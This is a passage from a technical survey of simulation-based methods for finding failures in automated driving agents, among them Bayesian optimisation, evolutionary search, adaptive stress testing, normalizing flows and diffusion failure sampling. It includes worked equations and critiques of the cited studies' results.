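| 55 m | −0.16 ± 0.94 | 21% | −0.13 ± 0.94 | 10% |

Before the crash, 55 m ranked slightly above 30 m despite its lower predicted score, because the surrogate's prediction for it was more uncertain. After the crash, 5 m ranks far above the others, so the search will keep testing values close to the crash it has already found.

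Awasthi and colleagues tested a non-learned motion planner as it approached a slower car on a two-lane highway. The planner could fail by leaving the road or by finding no valid plan. Five of ten searches missed one of these failure types within 150 runs when they chose tests by probability of improvement and used a score based on sideways displacement. Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the surrogate and tests its highest point, found both types every time.

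The searches needed fewer than 100 runs on average, compared with 1,331 for a full grid over three parameters. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because each failure type made up about 4% of the grid, so random draws from it would find both types after about 37 runs on average. With six parameters, one search took 472 runs to find a planning failure, while random draws would find one in about 28. Bayesian optimisation should have a larger advantage when failures are much rarer, but this experiment doesn't test that.

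A tester can also force the search to explore new regions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes a study of a pedestrian hidden from the driver's view. Each time the researchers found a critical scenario, they removed the region around it from the search space and restarted the search elsewhere.

Bayesian optimisation works well when the simulator is slow and there are only a few continuous parameters. It works less well when a tiny change in input flips the outcome, because the kernel models the outcome as a smooth function of the input. The kernel matrix K gains a row and a column with every run, so the surrogate becomes slow to compute after many thousands of runs.

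### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios instead of a statistical model. It scores every scenario and builds the next generation from the most dangerous ones. Suppose two cut-ins are described by gap, relative speed, cut-in time and friction, with values (20 m, 8 m/s, 2 s, 0.4) and (45 m, 12 m/s, 5 s, 0.8). Crossover cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends, which might give (20 m, 8 m/s, 5 s, 0.8) and (45 m, 12 m/s, 2 s, 0.4). Mutation changes a value at random, such as friction from 0.4 to 0.25. Selection carries the most dangerous scenarios over unchanged.

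*CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) applied evolutionary search to six junction scenarios written in Scenic and run in CARLA. Each scenario had seven parameters. The danger score ranged from 0 to 22, with 10 points for a collision and up to 12 for small distances and a short time to collision. A population of 100 evolved for 30 generations in each scenario, and the team compared the resulting 18,000 runs with 18,000 random ones.

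The evolutionary search produced 3,249 collisions and random sampling 2,482. Most of the difference arose in the last ten generations, when the evolutionary search produced 1,407 collisions and random sampling 803. Part of this gain came from avoiding parameter values that Scenic could not turn into a working simulation. Among valid runs in those generations, the collision rate was 26% for the evolutionary search and 19% for random sampling. The search also set the ego vehicle's speed and braking, so these collisions are weak evidence of weaknesses in any particular driving agent.

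Evolutionary search suits simulators that are fast enough for thousands of runs and can run a whole generation in parallel. It handles discrete choices such as lane number alongside continuous ones, and it doesn't need a smooth score. However, the population can cluster around one good solution, and Shimanuki and colleagues report that theirs tended to do this.

### Adaptive stress testing

Both methods so far fix their parameters before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances at every time step, so the pedestrian or the other car can respond to what the ego vehicle does. It looks for the most likely failure, since other road users can nearly always force some crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general method and applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system.

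The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step earns a reward. The solver, the program that searches for failures, chooses the actions, which are the disturbances. The system under test is part of the solver's environment.

If disturbances at different time steps are independent given the state, the probability density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities at each step. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

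log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ)

where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ the state at time t. The ideal reward follows from this. The solver receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, nothing extra when it reaches a failure, and minus infinity if the run ends without one. The total for a failing run is then its log probability density, so the run with the highest total is the most likely failure.

The simulator can be a black box. The solver only needs to reset it, advance it one step with chosen disturbances, and check whether the run has failed or ended. Because the disturbances fix everything that would otherwise be random, repeating a sequence of them reproduces the run exactly. A solver without access to the simulator's internal state can therefore identify the current state by the disturbances applied since the reset.

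### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cars. The ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s on an otherwise empty road. At each time step, the solver picks six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, each in two directions.

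Koren and colleagues modified the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that Parashar and Fan also tested, so that the driver treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. The driver ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb, a weakness the researchers left in place to see whether the search would exploit it.

Under the nominal distribution, every disturbance is Gaussian with mean zero, so the average pedestrian keeps walking. The solver's penalty at each step is log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbances are from their mean relative to their usual spread. With the study's variances, a forward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² gives M = 1.6 and a penalty of 0.95. The same acceleration sideways is much less likely, with M = 5 and a penalty of 1.8. A run that ends without a collision adds a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre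 between the car and the nearest pedestrian, which leads the solver towards closer encounters.

The penalty log(1 + M) only approximates the log probability, so the run with the highest reward is not always the most likely failure. For a Gaussian, the log density falls by M²/2, so one jolt with M = 4 lowers it by 8, while four small disturbances with M = 1 each lower it by 2 in total. The penalty is 1.6 for the jolt and 2.8 for the four small disturbances, so the jolt is penalized less even though it is less likely.

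Koren and colleagues compared two solvers, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences, simulates promising branches to the end and returns to those that scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Each branch is a seed for a random number generator, which produces all the disturbances at once. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the pedestrians' relative positions and velocities as input and outputs a distribution over disturbances. Training makes high-reward disturbances more likely.

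In the results table, distances are from the pedestrian's start to the centre of the lane, and a reward closer to zero means a more likely failure.

| | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
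| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

In all three cases, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found. Tree search could not reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero, and small errors accumulated over up to 100 steps. Even without that noise, the pedestrians took less likely paths under tree search.

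The difference in steps between tree search and deep reinforcement learning is smaller than it looks. Koren and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning needed under 1% of the steps tree search did, but it needed 43% with one pedestrian at 4 m. They also multiplied the tree search figures by 100, to represent repeating the search enough times to trust the result. With the pedestrian at 4 m, a single tree search found a collision in about 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning needed. In the other two cases it took about 4.9 million and 16 million steps, or about 6 and 16 times as many as deep reinforcement learning.

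That pedestrian did almost nothing unusual (the total penalty was only 1.7), because someone who walks steadily off the kerb reaches the car's path before it can stop. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this crash and suggest that it should look for people beyond the kerb. They blame the other two crashes on a pedestrian who walked towards the car, so those cases give an engineer nothing to fix.

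### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search rewarded for any collision may use its whole budget on crashes that aren't the ego vehicle's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du et al., 2019) changes the reward so that only crashes in which the ego vehicle drives badly count as failures.

To identify bad driving, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper responses. With their settings, in which cars react instantly and can brake at 0.7 g, the safe gap behind a slower car is

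d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × 0.7 g),

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. At 29 and 21 m/s, this is about 29 m. When two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, the rules say what each must do, such as braking hard enough. The reward counts a crash only if the ego vehicle broke these rules in more than a set share of time steps.

Corso and colleagues trained a solver with each reward on the single-pedestrian crossing and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each solver. In the most common kind of crash under the original reward, the car did nothing wrong. In one example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. Under the RSS reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every crash, and in most it did so for over a quarter of the run. In one crash, sensor noise caused the car not to stop for someone walking out in front of it.

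*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) instead filters collisions by the other car's behaviour. It discards a collision if the other car cut in or braked within a safe distance of the ego vehicle, or accelerated into it from behind. The safe distance assumes braking at 5 m/s², a 0.2 s reaction time and a 5 m margin. With the ego vehicle at 29 m/s and the other car at 21 m/s, that distance is 51 m, so any crash after a cut-in at 40 m would be discarded. Yet if the other car holds its speed, the ego vehicle needs only about 8 m of that gap to react and slow down. A crash there would be a serious fault in the agent, so the rule excludes some crashes that any competent driver would avoid, along with the unavoidable ones.

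Humeniuk and colleagues tested two learned agents, trained by reinforcement learning in HighwayEnv. They first trained an attacking car, giving it a bonus for valid crashes. An evolutionary search then varied the starting lanes, positions and speeds while replaying the attacker's recorded actions. The combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained attacker alone on the same budget.

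The most direct way to show that a crash was avoidable is to find another driver who avoids it in the same situation. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing searches for conditions in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision avoidance system with its predecessor. The method can't find a weakness that both systems share, so the choice of baseline matters.

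Sometimes no probability model limits what the attacking cars do, for instance when eight nearby cars each choose between changing lanes, accelerating and braking. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label traffic states as dangerous or safe, then trained a network on the labels to guide the solver. In one of two starting situations, the median share of time steps that RSS classes as unsafe was 32%, compared with 21% for a reward based on the distance to the car ahead. However, the learned reward doesn't account for likelihood, so the crashes it finds may be very improbable.

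### The same crash again and again

Corso and colleagues also showed how a search can keep finding the same easy failure. They used two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, where a failure meant coming within half a metre. They had the search produce 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

To address this, they gave the solver a larger reward for failures that differed from earlier ones. They compared two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. With this bonus and the same number of iterations, pedestrians still caused most of the failures the solver found. There were 15 of these, along with four in which the lead car braked too little and six in which the second car came too close to the first. They didn't combine the bonus with the RSS reward.

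Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the goal. The tester chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) explains the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, which changes a stored scenario at random, simulates the result and finds its cell. MAP-Elites stores the new scenario there if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one, so a thousand near-identical crashes fill only one cell. Stored scenarios also help the search reach new cells, since a small change to one can produce a scenario that belongs in a neighbouring cell.

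*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to recorded traffic. It makes small changes to the acceleration and steering of one recorded car, while a simple rule-based ego vehicle brakes and steers away if another car comes close. A collision with the ego vehicle scores 1, and a near miss scores e^(−distance), which is 0.37 at 1 m and 0.05 at 3 m. The grid has 4,000 cells, with 10 divisions for how strongly the steering was changed, 20 for the time of impact and 20 for its angle.

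When progress stalls, the program restarts from a stored scenario, giving priority to those with many empty cells around them. Huang and colleagues tested the program on a turn across traffic, a fast lane change and a U-turn. They found that it produced varied, dangerous scenarios with fewer simulations than random sampling or reinforcement learning.

The search promotes variety only in the chosen measures. Two side impacts at the same moment share a cell, even if one happened because the agent saw the car too late and the other because it steered the wrong way. The score also doesn't account for fault, so an unavoidable crash can occupy a cell in place of a more useful one. A tester could fix this by applying a fault rule before storing a scenario.

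Another way to deal with repetition is to group similar failures after the search. Humeniuk and colleagues turned each run into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped sequences that could be made to match with few edits. This reduced about 200 failures per agent to roughly 12 failure modes, which an engineer can inspect by hand.

### Using explanations to direct the search

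A danger score measures how bad a run was but doesn't show what the agent did wrong. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from inside the agent to choose the next scenarios, so it is not a black-box method.

In every frame, the program measures how much of the agent's attention falls on irrelevant parts of the image, how uncertain its steering, throttle and braking are, and how abruptly they change. It uses a weighted sum of these three measurements to pick out suspicious moments. A vision-language model then examines the frames around each moment, labels the driving reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and gives a diagnosis. A language model writes a scenario that targets the diagnosed weakness, and the simulator runs it. The program rejects scenarios that break physics or traffic rules, or that no longer provoke the weakness. The agent retrains on the rest, and the cycle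 repeats.

In one case, the agent kept its throttle slightly open and steered almost straight as a car approached in the wrong lane, then braked fully in the last frame. The diagnosis was hesitation, and the new scenarios required earlier braking. After retraining, the agent released the throttle and braked steadily while the other car was still some distance away.

Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with ChatScene and with LLM-Attacker, which uses several language-model agents to choose and direct an attacking vehicle. The table shows the share of critical scenarios that four learned agents completed without an infraction, averaged over five scenario types.

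| Agent | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The lead is large and consistent, but it measures how much the agents learned, not how many failure modes the search found. The test set also pools critical scenarios from all three generators, so each method's training probably resembled part of its test. Do and colleagues compared complete systems, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the explanations. They checked the explanations on one 13-frame turn. Covering the image regions the program marked as important changed the steering, while covering the same number of random patches had almost no effect.

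The results also suggest that many crashes with wrong-way drivers are avoidable. SPHINX's traffic rules require other vehicles to drive in the correct direction, and Do and colleagues give a car forced into oncoming traffic as an example of an unavoidable collision. But one of their five test types is a wrong-way driver, and the retrained agents completed 81% to 93% of those scenarios without an infraction. Excluding every wrong-way driver as unavoidable would have hidden a weakness that training could largely fix.

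## How does a normalizing flow learn several kinds of danger at once?

A normalizing flow is a generative model built from invertible functions. It can learn a probability distribution over dangerous scenarios, whereas the searches described so far mostly produce a list of crashes. A tester can then draw as many new scenarios from the distribution as needed and compute the exact density of each.

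Such a distribution usually needs several peaks, or modes. At a junction, a cyclist who starts on the left or the right may end up in the ego vehicle's path, while one who starts in between is harmless. A single Gaussian fits this badly because it either covers one peak and misses the other, or covers both and draws many of its samples from the harmless middle.

### From noise to an exact density

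A flow draws random noise z from a standard Gaussian and passes it through an invertible function to get a scenario x. To find the density at x, the program runs the function backwards to recover z, then corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around that point. In one dimension, this change-of-variables formula is

p(x) = p_z(z) × |dz/dx|.

For example, the function x = 2 + 0.5z maps z = 0, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.399, to x = 2. The function halves all distances, so dz/dx is 2, and the density at x = 2 is 0.399 × 2 = 0.80. At x = 3, z is 2, where the Gaussian density is 0.054, so the density of x is 0.054 × 2 = 0.11.

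A straight-line function can only turn one Gaussian into another. To produce two peaks, the function has to be steep in the middle, so that it spreads a narrow range of noise values over the gap between the peaks. The density in the gap is low because dz/dx is small there.

With several parameters, the correction factor is the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which is generally slow to compute. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoided this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the numbers into two groups, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

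b′ = b × exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where the scale s and the shift t are neural networks. Undoing the layer takes only a subtraction and a division, because a is still available to recompute s and t. The networks themselves never have to be inverted, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. The matrix of derivatives is triangular, and its determinant is simply the exponential of the sum of the scales.

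If a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the networks return s = 0.7 and t = 3, then b′ = 0.5 × e^0.7 + 3 = 0.5 × 2.01 + 3 = 4.0. The original noise point has density 0.242 × 0.352 = 0.085. The layer stretches the space by 2.01, so the new point has density 0.085 / 2.01 = 0.042. The next layer changes a and leaves b′ unchanged, and a stack of such layers can produce very irregular shapes.

A conditional flow takes an extra input that the user chooses. *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Winkler, Worrall and colleagues, 2019) passes this input to the scale and shift networks and also makes the starting Gaussian depend on it. If the input is the ego vehicle's planned route, one trained flow can generate different dangerous cyclists for a left turn and for driving straight on.

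### Weighting scenarios by danger

Ordinary training fits a flow to examples of what it should generate, but a tester doesn't start with many dangerous scenarios. In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the flow on all the scenarios they simulated and gave the dangerous ones more weight.

They first fitted a separate RealNVP model, q, to recorded cyclists from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. This prior estimates how common each combination of position and velocity is. The weight of a scenario is then

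w(x) = r(x) + βq(x),

where r is the risk and β sets how much realism counts. The risk is e^(−d), where d is the smallest distance in metres between the ego vehicle and the cyclist during the run.

Let π be the distribution from which the training scenarios come. Weighted maximum likelihood chooses the flow p that maximises

J(p) = ∫ π(x) w(x) log p(x) dx.

The best possible p follows in two steps. Let Z be the integral of πw, and define p*(x) = π(x)w(x)/Z, which is a proper probability density. Substituting it gives

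J(p) = Z ∫ p* log p* dx − Z ∫ p* log(p*/p) dx.

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. A sufficiently flexible flow therefore ends up with a density proportional to the sampling density times the weight. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (Baruah, 2025) derives the same result for physics problems, with the likelihood of the data as the weight.

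In the derivation, uniform sampling and β = 0 give a density proportional to e^(−d), so its logarithm is linear in the distance d. Ding and colleagues state that a scenario's log-likelihood is approximately proportional to its risk, and they plot a linear relationship between the two, but this doesn't follow from the derivation.

| Closest distance | Risk r | Log density at the optimum, relative to 0 m | Log density if it rose in step with r |
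|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.37 | −1 | −0.63 |
| 3 m | 0.05 | −3 | −0.95 |
| 10 m | 0.00005 | −10 | −1.00 |

The last column assumes a slope of 1. Under that rule, the flow would generate a 10 m miss about a third as often as an equally large region of direct hits. At the true optimum, it would generate one about 22,000 times less often. The plotted line may come from the non-uniform sampling or from the flow's imperfect fit. A tester who wants the linear relationship can sample uniformly and use e^(kr) as the weight, where k sets the slope.

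Ding and colleagues add realism and risk in the weight, whereas the failure distribution multiplies how common a scenario is by whether it fails. The illustrative table compares the two methods for three equally large groups of scenarios, sampled equally often.

| Scenario | r | q | Share with r + q | Share with r + 20q | Share with r × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an ordinary cyclist | 1 | 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 95% |
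| Ordinary cyclist passes at 3 m | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18% | 46% | 5% |
| Crash with a cyclist riding where nobody rides | 1 | 0 | 33% | 5% | 0% |

In the study's samples, adding the prior removed cyclists who rode in the opposite direction to the recorded ones. According to the formula, removing them requires a large β, which also fills the output with harmless traffic. Multiplying instead of adding avoids this trade-off, but it relies entirely on q being accurate for rare cyclists.

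### A sampler that moves on

A tester could draw each new round of training scenarios from the flow itself instead of sampling uniformly, but every round would then multiply the density by the weight w again. If two peaks start out equal and have weights of 1 and 0.9, the second peak's share falls to 11% after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* that this loop eventually collapses to the single highest-scoring point. Their proof concerns flow matching, which trains a velocity field to carry samples from one distribution to another, but the same algebra applies to any model that fits its weighted data perfectly.

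Ding and colleagues use a separate sampler, which moves scenarios uphill on

c(x) = r(x) − γp(x),

where γ is a constant. Suppose γ is 1 and the risk at the left-hand peak is 0.9. Before the flow has learned that peak, c is 0.9 there. Once the flow's density has risen to 0.8, c is only 0.1, which is lower than in the surrounding region, so the scenarios move away and can reach another peak.

The simulator doesn't provide a slope, so the program estimates one by trying small random changes. If starting the cyclist 1 m further along gives c = 0.5 and starting 1 m further back gives 0.3, the slope is about (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1 per metre. In four dimensions, the program averages over many random directions. Each trial needs a simulation to measure r, but the flow gives p directly.

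In a toy problem with four peaks, a sampler that followed r alone got stuck on one. A second sampler, which added a bonus for uncertainty estimated with a Gaussian process, reached all four but collected unbalanced data and used samples on unimportant regions. A sampler that subtracted γp also reached all four and spread its samples more evenly.

The method may still fail to find some peaks in a driving problem. Risk falls exponentially with distance, so it is almost flat wherever the cyclist misses the car by 10 m or more. The sampler has little slope to follow there and may never reach a peak surrounded by wide misses. The flow's optimal density is proportional to πw, so a scenario can have a high density because it is dangerous, because it is common, or because the sampler spent a long time near it.

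### The cyclist at the junction

The main test used a junction in CARLA. Two numbers described the cyclist's starting position and two described its velocity, which stayed constant. The Intelligent Driver Model drove the ego vehicle, so this comparison didn't involve a learned agent. For each method, Ding and colleagues sampled 1,000 scenarios for ten routes and averaged the routes' collision rates. The ± figures show the spread between routes.

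| Method | Simulator queries in training | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | none | 9% ± 1% |
| Hand-designed scenarios | none | 35% ± 21% |
| Grid search | 100,000,000 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, one Gaussian | 1,000 | 97% ± 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixture of Gaussians | 1,000 | 98% ± 1% |
| Flow with uniform sampler | 100,000 | 100% |
| Flow with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 100% |
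| Flow with adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% |

The hand-designed scenarios came from a CARLA driving competition and started the cyclist based on the ego vehicle's position. They didn't adapt to the route, which explains their large spread. The 100% for grid search presumably covers only the dangerous scenarios it selected, since scenarios from a complete grid should cause collisions about as often as uniformly sampled ones.

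The adaptive sampler needed about 33 times fewer training queries than the uniform one. But the collision rate in this test was 9%, so 3,000 uniform draws would already produce about 270 crashes, spread across the dangerous regions in proportion to their size. At that rate, training the flow saves simulations only if the tester wants more than about 300 crashes. The saving would be much larger if one run in a million crashed, though the sampler's first slope would also be harder to find.

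### Why 100% can mean one kind of crash

Ding and colleagues found that the samples from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo variant were all concentrated on one peak, although this variant looks best in the table, with a perfect collision rate after only 1,000 queries.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a scenario as a ball on a landscape whose height at each point is minus the logarithm of the target density, so likely regions are valleys. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a while and takes the end point as the next candidate. As *Sampling from high-dimensional, multimodal distributions using automatically tuned, tempered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) explains, the ball can't climb higher than the energy of its push allows, so it rarely crosses a high ridge into another valley.

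If the target density is proportional to r, the height is the closest distance in metres. In four dimensions, the chance that a push has enough energy to climb a height h is (1 + h)e^(−h). If every path to the other peak passes through scenarios where the closest distance is 7 m greater than in a crash, at most 0.7% of pushes are strong enough. For 14 m, the figure is about one in 80,000. The push must also point in the right direction. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, found that the method often does no better than a random walk when the peaks are well separated.

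The flow then misses the same scenarios as the sampler, because its optimum is proportional to πw. The learned density is zero for any scenario the sampler never draws, however dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning had a similar problem, in that even with a mixture of Gaussians, one component ended up with nearly all the weight.

The collision rate doesn't measure how many kinds of danger a generator covers. Suppose half of all dangerous cyclists come from the left and half from the right. A generator that produces only the ones from the left still scores 100%. If engineers then fix how the agent responds to those cyclists, the agent will pass every generated test but still hit cyclists from the right. A useful comparison would also report how many peaks each method found and what share of samples fell at each peak. Ding and colleagues relied on plots of the samples for this.

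Newer work shows the same weakness in collision rates. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to add one road user to a traffic scene, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on simulation results. They compared it with a simpler method that guided the added road user to start within 10 m of the ego vehicle. The simpler method caused collisions in 9.1% of scenarios, against 4.2% for the fine-tuned model. But the ego vehicle was at fault in only about a tenth of those collisions, compared with almost a quarter for the fine-tuned model, so the at-fault collision rates were nearly equal (0.87% and 0.97%). Close placement also led to a single failure mode and missed dangers that develop from further away. TTC fell below 3 s in 1.1% of runs with close placement and 5.6% with fine-tuning.

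### Bridges between the peaks

Even with perfect training data, a flow has trouble keeping its peaks apart. It transforms a single Gaussian with a continuous function, so it can make the probability between two peaks very low but not zero. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows a RealNVP model that joins separate peaks with a thin filament of probability. In the junction example, scenarios from this filament would contain a harmless cyclist who starts between the two dangerous positions.

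Baruah tested a remedy: starting from a mixture of Gaussians. On a two-dimensional problem with three peaks, the divergence from the correct distribution fell from 0.036 with one starting Gaussian to 0.012 with three. Two starting Gaussians also lowered the divergence, but did worse than one on another measure, the distance that probability would have to move to match the correct distribution. The training loss was almost identical in all three cases, so a tester who watched only the loss would not notice the bridges.

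A flow can also give each peak slightly the wrong share of the probability. In a four-dimensional physics problem with a known answer, the larger peak should hold 81.1% of the probability, and flows that started from one Gaussian gave it 82.4%. Five separately trained flows agreed to within about 0.1 points, which made them look more accurate than they were. Flows that started from two Gaussians were slightly closer, at 81.9% on average. Baruah reweighted the samples from one such flow using its exact density and got 81.0%. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) similarly uses a flow's density to estimate the risk of automated vehicles.

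Ding and colleagues also recommend drawing the noise from a narrower Gaussian after training, to get more likely and therefore riskier scenarios. They used a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 when they tested six trained agents. According to *Temperature Steerable Flows and Boltzmann Generators* (2021), narrowing the noise sharpens the density as intended if the function stretches space equally everywhere. RealNVP's functions don't, and a flow needs unequal stretching to produce separate peaks.

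Narrowing the noise fed to a flow can distort its samples, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a flow turns a standard Gaussian into two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise near zero maps to the gap and the inner slopes of the peaks. If the noise is narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.2, about 99.9% of samples fall on the inner side of a peak, and half lie more than 0.6 short of its centre. Flows in four dimensions have more freedom, so the effect may be weaker, but a tester should check narrowed samples against the full set before relying on their variety.

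### What the junction test leaves open

With only four parameters, a grid search is conceivable, though it would take many simulations. The test therefore can't show whether the sampler would still find every peak in a full junction scenario, which has dozens of parameters. Estimating a slope generally takes more simulations as the number of parameters grows, and fixed sampling gets worse even faster. In Baruah's four-dimensional problem, uniform sampling already needed about 4,700 evaluations for each effective training sample.

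The cyclist in the test always rides straight on at a constant speed, which removes much of what makes cyclists hard to predict. A real cyclist may brake, swerve or look at the driver and wait. The risk score r also doesn't consider who is at fault. Combining it with one of the fault rules from adaptive stress testing would address this.

The query counts are also approximate. Ding and colleagues recorded them when the distribution of samples looked stable to a person, so the gap between 3,000 and 100,000 is convincing, but the gap between 1,000 and 3,000 is less so. A distribution can look stable because the sampler has stopped finding new peaks.

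Finally, the quality of the prior depends on how well it fits unusual traffic. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) fitted a flow to 2,916 recorded motorway cut-ins, using four parameters, and compared it with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian on every recorded case and adds them up. The flow usually predicted held-out cut-ins better. For the most extreme ones, the kernel method did better when the researchers used 40% of the data or less, and about equally well with more. When they simulated a driver model on scenarios from each method, the collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with the kernel method. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, because nearly all the collisions come from the edge of the data, where there are few recordings to check either model against.

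## How can a diffusion model sample the whole range of failures?

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Testers have trained such models to generate disturbances, such as sequences of sensor errors, that make a system fail. These models generate up to 1,200 numbers for a single run, whereas Ding and colleagues' flow described a cyclist with four. The aim is also more demanding, because the models should produce each kind of failure as often as it would occur among real failures.

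### The failure distribution

As before, x is a sequence of disturbances with nominal density p(x), and f(x) is the resulting run. The robustness ρ measures how far the run stays from failure, for example by the smallest distance between two vehicles. The run fails if ρ is at or below a threshold r_fail. The failure distribution is then

p(x | failure) = 1[ρ(f(x)) ≤ r_fail] × p(x) / P(failure),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is Bayes' rule. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) treats the nominal distribution as the prior, the indicator as the likelihood and the failure distribution as the posterior. The failure probability is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Many samplers can work without that constant, so a tester can draw failures before knowing how common they are.

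Adaptive stress testing looks for the x with the highest density, which may represent few of the actual failures. Suppose one failure mode has a density twice as high as another's but occupies a region a tenth as large. It contains only 0.2/1.2, or 17%, of the failures, so fixing it leaves five-sixths of them in place. In the most likely failure, sensor errors are also near zero wherever they don't contribute to the crash, whereas a real sensor is noisy throughout the run.

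### Removing noise in steps

To train a diffusion model, a program takes real examples and gradually drowns them in noise. Each step shrinks the example x slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance β:

x_k = √(1 − β_k) × x_(k−1) + √β_k × noise.

After many steps, almost nothing of the example remains. Halfway through, when half the original variance is left, a value of 3 has become 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. If ε is 1, the result is 2.83.

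A neural network receives the 2.83 and the step number, and learns to predict ε. If it correctly predicts 1, the program can recover the original as (2.83 − 0.71)/0.71 = 3. The prediction is usually less certain, so the program removes only a little noise at a time. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for each backward step, which also adds a little fresh noise. To generate a new sample, the program starts from pure noise and runs all the steps backwards. If the data have two peaks, small random differences early on determine which peak a sample ends up in.

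The network can take further inputs. If these include the robustness of each training example, a user can later request disturbances with a chosen robustness. Unlike a normalizing flow, however, a diffusion model doesn't directly give the exact density of each sample, which makes it harder to correct the samples by reweighting.

### Tightening the threshold

Training on failures requires failures, which are rare. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, get round this by approaching failure in stages. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

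1. Draw disturbances from the nominal distribution, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold at a low quantile of these scores, such as the median, and train the diffusion model on the disturbances and their scores.
3. Request new disturbances with robustness values spread evenly between the failure threshold and the current threshold.
4. Simulate them, add them to the stored data and lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new scores.
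5. Retrain on all stored runs at or below the new threshold, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

Their simplest problem has two disturbances, x₀ and x₁, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The robustness is 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁), so a sample fails if x₁ is at least 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3. The failures are split evenly between the top left and top right corners of the plane. An optimiser would converge to either (3, 3) or (−3, 3), the two most likely failures, and its objective would not require it to find the other.

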